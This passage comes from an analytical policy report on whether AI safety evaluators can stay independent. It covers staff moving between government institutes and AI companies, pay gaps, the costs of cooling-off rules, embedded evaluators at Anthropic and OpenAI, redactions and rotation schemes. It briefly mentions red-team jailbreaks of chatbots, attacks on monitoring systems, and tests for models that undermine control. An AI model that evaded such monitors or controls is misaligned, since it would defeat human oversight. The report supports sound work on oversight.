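The most detailed public agreement on shares covers one person, Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who became chair of the British institute's predecessor in June 2023. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, a page last updated in February 2025 by DSIT, the institute's parent department, records that he sold stakes in Anthropic and three other AI companies. He sold them at their value when he became chair, so he could not profit from any later rise. He also gave up any personal gain from his shares in a fifth company, Stability AI.

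Hogarth remained a partner at the investment firm Plural, but agreed not to pass on confidential information or take part in the firm's decisions about companies within the institute's scope. The page listed his term as ending in December 2025, but he was still chair in May 2026, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

Selling Anthropic shares early meant giving up a large potential gain. The New York Times reported that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a £10,000 stake from early 2023 would be worth £2.25 million if the share price had risen in proportion to the company's value. The real gain would be smaller because Anthropic has issued new shares to raise money. An engineer with most of their savings in such shares might turn down a government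 job that required selling them.

The rules for other staff are less clear from public documents.

| Body and date of the document | Length of appointment | Shares and other interests | Later jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| British institute, 2024 advertisement and 2026 careers page | 12 to 24 months in the advertisement | No rule for ordinary staff on the careers page | Nothing on the careers page |
| US center, February 2026 advertisement | Extendable for up to four years | Confidential financial disclosure on joining and every year | Nothing in the advertisement |
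| EU AI Office, July 2026 call | One year, extendable to six in total | Conflict-of-interest rules apply, without details | Nothing specific |
| EU scientific panel, 2025 regulation | Two years, renewable | Public declaration of interests; no job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence during the term | Nothing in the articles on terms and independence |

Even when a job advertisement lists no restrictions on later employment, general rules for public employees still apply. In the US these mainly restrict contact with former colleagues. British civil servants and EU staff may need clearance for some outside jobs for up to two years after leaving. These rules were not designed for AI evaluators, and applicants would struggle to learn from the recruitment pages whether they could later move to OpenAI or Google.

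### Who has moved

Several senior people at these bodies came from AI companies.

| Person | Earlier post | Later post | Date of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | Head of the governance team at OpenAI | Chief technology officer of the British institute | By August 2025, when she also became the prime minister's AI adviser |
| Geoffrey Irving | Team leader at OpenAI, then at DeepMind | Chief scientist of the British institute | 2024 |
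| Simon Möller | Google | EU AI Office's safety unit | By autumn 2025 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | Head of the US center | April 2026, for four days |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute | Anthropic | After leaving the institute in early 2025 |

The AI Security Institute presents Leung's and Irving's experience as a strength, and Irving's *Why I joined AISI* encouraged other technical people to follow him into government. People also move between public bodies. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from the British institute to the EU AI Office, and at least two people went the other way in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The British institute pays more, which may have been a reason those two moved.

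The moves into government are easier to trace because the bodies advertise them. By November 2026, the British institute's careers page listed Irving and its research director, Yarin Gal, as former staff, but not where they had gone. Reich said that a few other people had left the US institute by March 2025, all by choice, and that most of the staff were still there. So the table can't show whether more people enter government from AI companies or leave it for them. None of these moves is evidence that anyone softened a finding.

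When a government has no published rule on former employers, outsiders can't easily tell whether it removes an official to prevent a conflict of interest or to punish a company it dislikes. The administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote that many people attributed his removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. A rule that applied equally to former employees of every AI company could have settled, before Burns was appointed, whether his ties disqualified him.

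Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. An official told The Next Web that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Such turnover loses experience, as a strict term limit would, but gives little protection against capture, because a successor who can also be replaced within months has no more job security than their predecessor.

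### The pay gap

AI companies pay technical staff far more than any of these governments.

| Employer | Annual pay for technical staff | Date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | 2025 |
| US center | $121,785 to $197,200 | February 2026 |
| British institute | Up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders | May 2026 |
| Top AI companies | Often over $1 million, and sometimes hundreds of millions | 2025 |

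The US figures come from NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), and the AI Office and company figures come from Transformer. A company salary of $1 million is about five times the top of the British and American ranges and eight times the top of the AI Office's.

The British institute could offer even £145,000 only by going outside the normal pay scale. One of its advertisements, copied on the job site Jobijoba, lists a base salary of £68,770 plus a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230. The government also pays about 29% of base salary into a pension, or nearly £20,000 at that level.

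Many of the institute's staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers, and some described their time there to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which is by definition temporary. Someone may accept low pay to do important work for two years but not for twenty, so many of these people would probably leave early even if every post were permanent.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Transformer that the AI Office also lost candidates because hiring was slow and they took other jobs while they waited. The office can hire only EU citizens, and many European specialists prefer London or the United States to Brussels. Any new restriction would apply to an already small pool of candidates.

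### What a two-year cooling-off period would cost

Suppose a researcher who could earn $1 million a year at an AI company leaves a government post that paid $195,000 a year. A new rule bars them from AI companies for two years, so they work for a nonprofit evaluator that pays $300,000 a year (an assumed figure, between public and company pay). They give up $700,000 a year, or $1.4 million over the two years, which is more than three and a half times the pay for a two-year government term.

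For a person deciding whether to apply, the cooling-off period adds to the pay lost by taking the government job. Earning $195,000 a year instead of $1 million for two years means giving up $1.61 million. The cooling-off period raises the total to $3.01 million, nearly double. These figures leave out taxes and any growth in the value of company shares, which could make a delay much more expensive.

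| Applicant | Pay without the rule | Pay during the two years | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with a $1 million company offer | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Researcher with a $400,000 company offer | $400,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| Professor returning to a university | $150,000 | $150,000 | None |
| Official staying in government | $195,000 | $195,000 | None |

The rule would therefore deter the people companies most want to hire. They would include some excellent evaluators as well as the people most tempted to please a future employer, and the rule can't deter only the second group. More of the remaining applicants would be academics, career officials and people without a large offer from a company. The studies of American utility commissioners and state legislators also suggest that such restrictions change who seeks these jobs.

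The rule would also favor people who are already rich. An early employee of an AI company who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford two years at a nonprofit much more easily than a new graduate with debts. So a rule meant to distance evaluators from the industry could bring in more people who made their money there.

A narrower rule would bar people only from companies they had examined. This would barely restrict someone who had worked on one company's models, but would be almost a complete ban for members of the British institute's red team, which attacks models from several leading companies.

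A small agency would struggle to afford paying former staff during the restricted period. If ten people left each year, it would be paying 20 at any time. At $195,000 each, this would cost $3.9 million a year, or 39% of the US center's budget of about $10 million. The British institute has £66 million a year, so paying 20 people £145,000 each would take only about 4% of its budget. Even with the $195,000 annual payment, the researcher with the $1 million offer would lose $1.61 million over the restricted period if they had no other income.

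### Whether industry experience helps or biases

One reason to hire from companies is to make up for limited access to information. The British institute's researchers don't receive information about how companies train their best models, according to The New York Times. Someone who has trained such models can guess what a company probably did and ask better questions about it. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher formerly at DeepMind, told Transformer that people who design AI rules need to understand training and deployment in detail, for example to decide what a company must make auditable.

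The institute's results are at least consistent with this view. With former OpenAI and DeepMind staff in senior posts, it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its red team recently took about six hours to get OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips. However, some of the necessary skill evidently comes from outside the AI companies. The head of the red team, Xander Davies, joined after studying at Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, was previously AI chief at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported.

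Critics of industry hiring can accept all of this and still worry about evaluators' judgment. A former company researcher may be skilled at breaking safeguards and still think it normal to release a model whose safeguards break in six hours, because every company does. This kind of cultural capture would show up in how serious the evaluator thinks the flaws are, so finding many flaws is weak evidence against it.

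Reich describes AI research as an immature discipline with few shared norms. He contrasts it with biomedicine, where conferences and journals shut out a Chinese scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos. He says he is still waiting for an example of an AI developer who broke no law but suffered professionally for violating a norm. If he is right, a doctor who joins a health regulator brings professional standards that may conflict with an employer's interests, while an AI researcher brings fewer of them. The Dutch survey of financial supervisors suggested that such standards may protect against identifying too closely with the industry.

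Some former employees left a company because they believed it took too many risks, and they may be harder on it than a stranger would be. An oversight body can't tell from a CV whether an applicant is one of them or someone who left on good terms and hopes to return. It could have staff with company experience run the tests, then have both those staff and colleagues from other fields, such as aviation safety or medicine, independently rate how serious the results are. If the two groups regularly disagreed, comparing their ratings would show which was more lenient, though not which was right.

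### Records that could reveal leniency

To test whether career moves affect judgments, an oversight body would need to link each judgment to the evaluator who made it. It would have to record the evaluator's past employers and shareholdings, their first rating of each flaw, any later change, and the final wording. It would also need to know where evaluators worked in the several years after leaving, and which job offers they turned down.

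The body could then compare how an evaluator treated a past or future employer with how they treated other companies, as researchers did with patent examiners. But companies' models differ, so a mild rating may be correct. A second evaluator could check it by rating the same test results with the company's name removed. This will not always work, because a specialist may recognise a model from its answers.

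The small number of evaluators is a bigger obstacle. Suppose evaluators call 60% of the flaws they find at other companies serious, but only 50% of those at their future employer. A study would need nearly 400 independent judgments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. If ten evaluators a year left for AI companies, and each had made six judgments about the company they joined, collecting enough data would take more than six years. Detecting a gap of 20 percentage points would take less than two years. The British and American bodies could get an answer sooner by pooling their records, but only if they had agreed beforehand on what counts as a serious flaw.

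Outside researchers could not do this work now, because the British institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, and the financial disclosures of the US center's staff are confidential. A public auditor with security clearance could hold the linked records and publish only the totals. The auditor would need to start before staff leave, because former evaluators have little reason to answer a questionnaire about where they work now.

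## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Since October 2026, AI companies have given a few private evaluators desks, laptops and logins, which let them see much more of the companies' work than the British institute can. But these embedded evaluators risk coming to share the outlook of the people they work among.

There are good reasons to accept that risk. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the behavior behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that behavior arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models. For example, an evaluator with only the finished model can't find out whether the company's monitors cover everywhere its staff use it.

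### Two pledges and an accord

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges 2026). The evaluators would check that each company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models. Amodei promised that Anthropic would start without waiting for its rivals and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026).

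Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI). Signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, and the 31 December deadline for hiring auditors follows from this promise. The accord is a weaker commitment than Amodei's or Altman's, because a company can hire an auditor without giving anyone the access an employee has.

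Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require some redactions. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives them less access and less freedom to publish than METR.

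A month later OpenAI named four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research set out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did the same in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and company | Stay and task | What the company can keep out of print |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access; assess risks from Anthropic's models | Non-public information, but it can't block a report |
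| Accenture at Anthropic | A partnership with investment planned over five years; tests models and safeguards | More than it can with METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; look for models that undermine attempts to control them | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study models' internal workings; help OpenAI monitor and debug training | Confidential information; OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
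| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments, one of a large training run and one of OpenAI's monitoring | Confidential information; OpenAI can also ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests | Non-public information, and all results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

### Who pays, and who can end it

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture but would prefer that the money came from a common pool or from government. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic's share alone averages $200 million a year, twenty times the budget of the US government's center. Accenture has many clients,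 so it depends less on any one contract than a small evaluator would. But it also helps businesses adopt AI, so it may benefit when its customers trust the models it has examined.

METR takes no cash from AI companies for its services, but it accepts tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and a temporary workspace.

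No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep any of these evaluators. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and that METR's staff know this. If Anthropic ended that access halfway through an assessment, METR could embarrass it by telling the public. Declining to renew a six-week pilot would attract much less attention, so in this respect a short fixed term may leave an evaluator more exposed than an open-ended arrangement.

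Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while the terms of a more important second project are still open. Although the first stay lasts only six weeks, the two sides expect to deal with each other again, as in the favor game. This could affect the first report even if Transluce's staff are not corrupt, because they could simply want to do the better study. One protection is Transluce's promise to publish which access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

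OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, which examines it, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025 and may still own part of it. A cooling-off period for individuals would not cover the sale of a whole evaluation firm. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and Goodfire's findings are meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. This work may make the models safer, but informing the public about their safety is a different job.

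### An employee's access, with exceptions

In September, Altman pledged employee-like access. Transluce says its own access "is not comparable" to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages.

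Staff often know about problems that no document records, so the rules on whom evaluators can talk to matter. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo Research may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who wanted to raise a concern privately would therefore have to expect the company to find out.

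Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, since an engineer's casual remark may well be wrong. But it also lets OpenAI keep an awkward fact from being published if only its staff know it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

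OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because OpenAI opened up voluntarily and the evaluators are credible, but he considers Altman's pledge unmet. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the earlier pledge.

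### METR's November assessment of Anthropic

The first big test of deep access came on 5 November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. If models can do most of the work of building better models, progress could become too fast for anyone to check, so the size of the speedup matters for judging how dangerous the next few models might be.

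For this work Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report and a large amount of other unpublished data. According to NPR, METR concluded that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's model development. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, a judgment that a captured evaluator might well have left out.

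METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when Anthropic redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence, showing which items it could discuss.

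Anthropic had a serious reason not to publish the evidence. A detailed account of how a leading company automates its research could help rivals do the same, and many people who worry about AI would consider that a harm in itself. But publishing it would also have let outsiders check METR's reasoning, and METR says much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in more than one way. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained very uncertain about how to put it together.

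When evidence is this ambiguous, an evaluator who identifies with a company may favor the more comfortable of two reasonable interpretations. Readers of METR's report know that METR made such judgments, but they can't see most of the evidence it was judging.

Just over two weeks earlier, METR had published another review of the same August risk report on quite different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

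Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, although it could have blocked all of it. It removed a great deal from the November report, after promising not to block METR's reports. This is probably because the October reviewers had read only the risk report, while the November team had seen much more that Anthropic wanted to protect. A company's right to redact non-public information covers little when an evaluator works mostly from public sources. It covers most of the evidence when the evaluator has an employee's access, because nearly everything the evaluator learns is then non-public.

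One of the METR evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job at the time of the assessment. METR disclosed this itself, and *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) drew attention to it. The patent examiners described earlier were more generous to firms that later hired them, so it is reasonable to worry about bias, although nothing suggests that this evaluator softened any findings. Readers who learn of such a conflict can normally check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but here the redactions prevent much of that checking.

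### Friends, offices and donors

Gyges argued in September, before METR's team moved in, that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, mainly because of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to step aside, and that METR would probably fail a similar test.

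That goes further than the evidence, because METR's disclosure does not show which staff have these ties, or whether any of the six people at Anthropic do. Gyges sensibly proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. The firm could do this without seeing any of Anthropic's secrets.

Sharing a building with AI company staff may matter more than any one friendship. Reviewers recommended separate offices for US bank examiners, but METR's evaluators also meet AI company staff at their own base, Constellation. An evaluator could go from Anthropic's offices to Constellation and back without spending a day among people outside the field.

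Gyges also describes financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its funds from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organisation from which METR split off. METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

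METR's *Updates* put the commitments it raised in the six months to August 2026 at about $71 million. If that total includes the RAND money, the RAND money is about 14% of it, between the 10% and 15% thresholds that some audit rules use for a single client. The comparison is loose because a foundation doesn't buy audits and a program at RAND decided on the grant. But METR's donors may share an interest in Anthropic's success, and a fee rule that covers only clients would not address that.

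Finally, Gyges argues that voluntary access is not regulation, because a bank can't opt out of supervision and its supervisors have legal powers. That is true, but New York's bank examiners had legal powers and still let problems pass. METR's power comes almost entirely from publishing its findings, so it is weakest where Anthropic can redact them.

### The evaluators' defense

The best evidence in METR's favor is what it has published about Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It found that the argument relied on a staff survey with too few respondents, badly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted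 the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

METR published both this original review and an updated one that took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, with an appendix on the differences. Outsiders can therefore check whether any finding was softened between the two versions. None of the bank examiners' agencies offered a comparable record.

A sceptic could reply that METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in both May and November but accepted its conclusion each time. Those conclusions may have been right, but an evaluator that wanted to seem independent without doing much damage would behave the same way. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is correct.

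Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, offers a more general defense in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that outsiders should not have to trust an evaluator's judgment at all. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and tough, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, although its prompts and code were not published.

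By that standard the November assessment did much worse, because of Anthropic's redactions. Cotra accepts that redactions will always leave some gap. Deep access conflicts with open evidence, because the more an evaluator sees of a company's research, the less of it the company will want to publish.

Apollo Research emphasizes a narrower right, which it calls meta-transparency, to explain publicly under what conditions it worked and what it could not assess. Apollo considers OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Disclosing these limits keeps readers from believing that an evaluator saw more than it did, but doesn't reveal what was in the part it didn't see.

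Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, adds that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is discussing an evaluator's role with Anthropic. Repeatable tests would help with some of METR's work, such as its attacks on monitoring systems, but would help less with the November question, since nobody can rerun the month in which Anthropic's staff did their research.

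### Gaps in the AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Among other things, AEF-1 requires that the company under evaluation not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and that the evaluator clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist turns the conditions into specific questions. METR filled it in for Anthropic, and Transluce will use the standard to document its conditions at OpenAI.

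When Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's ties to the AI industry, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman then searched it for loopholes. Its checklist has a question about whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the company or a direct competitor, but none specifically about people who left last month, recently finished a consulting job there, or have a job offer. METR could therefore truthfully answer "no" even if one of its evaluators were discussing a job with Anthropic.

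In a similar case, a researcher left OpenAI for METR and contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist did not list the earlier job. Another researcher had consulted for OpenAI and later co-wrote a Transluce report that examined an OpenAI model.

The criticism is a little too strong in one respect, because the general duty to disclose conflicts arguably covers a job negotiation even though no checklist question does, and METR did disclose this one. But a specific question is harder to overlook than a general duty, which relies on the evaluator to recognise its own conflict.

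Requiring evaluators to disclose competing interests is an easy fix, because other fields already do it. The scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. For an AI evaluator making a declaration in December 2026, that period would start within days of ChatGPT's release, so the rule would cover almost every relevant job. Because the rule only requires disclosure, it wouldn't shrink the pool of qualified people.

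American cardiologists have a stricter rule that would suit the METR case. Guideline panel members with ties to a relevant company may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations those ties affect. Similarly, an evaluator in talks about a job could keep running tests and explaining the results while colleagues decided how serious the findings were. At least one company has accepted that an evaluator's next job matters, since OpenAI's pilot protocols cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods.

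Control by a competitor is harder to deal with. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but Bak-Coleman found no express bar on control by a rival. If Anthropic still holds a stake in Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose it but could keep assessing OpenAI. A rival's influence would probably make an evaluator too harsh. This would give OpenAI a fair reason to dismiss the findings, even though it isn't capture by the company under evaluation.

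Bak-Coleman also faults AEF-1 for letting donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies and for doing nothing about evaluators' hope of future access. No checklist could stop an evaluator such as Transluce from having that hope.

### What staffing rules could change

Rotation and lotteries would help with some of these problems and leave others exactly as they are.

| Problem | Rotation or fixed terms | Random assignment |
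|---|---|---|
| Friendships that form at one company | Help, since the evaluator leaves | Helps if the draw is repeated |
| Friendships across the whole field | Little help; the successor may have the same friends | Little help |
| Job talks during an assessment | No help, and a term's end may prompt them | Little help |
| Hope of a second invitation | No help if the company invites the organisation | Helps, since leniency no longer wins the next assignment |
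| A company's choice of a friendly evaluator | No help if the company chooses the successor | Helps, unless the company can reject the result |
| Donors with a stake in the company | No help | Helps only if the pool includes evaluators with other donors |
| Withdrawal of access | No help | No help |
| Redaction of evidence | No help | No help |

Random assignment would help most here, because each company now picks its own evaluators. Transluce also needs OpenAI's approval for every member of its team, and OpenAI may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is unavoidable for people who will handle an unreleased model, but someone other than the company should rule on its objections, as with objections to arbitrators.

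A lottery also works only if several organisations can do the same job, and the four at OpenAI do different jobs. Transluce reviews alignment tests and Goodfire analyses models' internal workings, so swapping them would waste the skills of both.

Rotation could even make redactions harder to contest. A team that has spent a year inside a company can tell when a redacted passage is central and argue for restoring it, while a newcomer may accept the company's word that it's a routine secret. The threat of losing access works on newcomers and veterans alike, since the company can remove either within a day.

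A second reader who sees the full findings would help with redaction. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. This is useful, but the committee oversees OpenAI on behalf of the foundation, so the unredacted report stays within OpenAI's own governance system.

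### How many evaluators rotation would need

If each of the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors had an embedded team of six, as Anthropic has now, the teams would need 36 people. According to Gyges, METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees in all, and he doubts that more than a small fraction of them evaluate models.

If a rule also required evaluators to serve for two years at one company and then spend two years away from all such work, every post would need two people, one serving and one away, and the total would double from 36 to 72. If evaluators could move straight to another company, 36 would still be enough.

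| Rule after a two-year stint | People needed for 36 posts |
|---|---|
| Move straight to another company | 36 |
| Six months away first | 45 |
| Two years away first | 72 |
| Two years away, plus three months of overlap with each predecessor | 76 or 77 |

These totals assume that everyone comes back. With two-year stints, 18 posts open each year. If half of the people who finish their two years away choose not to return, nine new people must be recruited and trained each year, equal to about a quarter of METR's present staff.

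Moving evaluators straight to the next company seems to need far fewer people, and an evaluator who spent two years at each of the six would be away from the first for ten years, twice as long as US audit partners have to stay away. But Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to keep it from other AI developers, and it would be unlikely to welcome an evaluator taking the same knowledge straight to OpenAI. METR as an organisation already works at both companies, which suggests that confidentiality agreements can partly address this concern. If companies insisted on a gap, six months might be long enough for the most sensitive details to become outdated, and would raise the total by nine people instead of 36.

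Direct moves also protect less against capture. They end an evaluator's daily contact with one company's staff, but the evaluator stays in the same small industry, with the same likely employers and many of the same friends. Two years at a university or in aviation safety would give the evaluator colleagues who don't care about Anthropic's opinion. That time away is a form of social embedding, and it accounts for the other 36 people.

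The obstacle is probably a shortage of people who can do the work, rather than money. At $300,000 a year, the salary assumed earlier for a nonprofit evaluator, 36 people would cost $10.8 million a year and 72 would cost $21.6 million, including pay for their time away. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest about $400 million a year. Some of the people Accenture trains could fill the shortage if they were free to examine companies other than the one that paid for their training.

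Teams would also have to replace their members gradually. If three of a team's six members left each year, the other three would have a year's experience of the company's systems when the newcomers arrived. Apollo's team at OpenAI has only four months and Transluce's has six weeks, far less than the one to two years that nuclear inspectors said they needed to learn a plant. The OpenAI pilots will end long before a two-year limit could matter and, if evaluators learn at the inspectors' pace, probably before they know where to look for problems.
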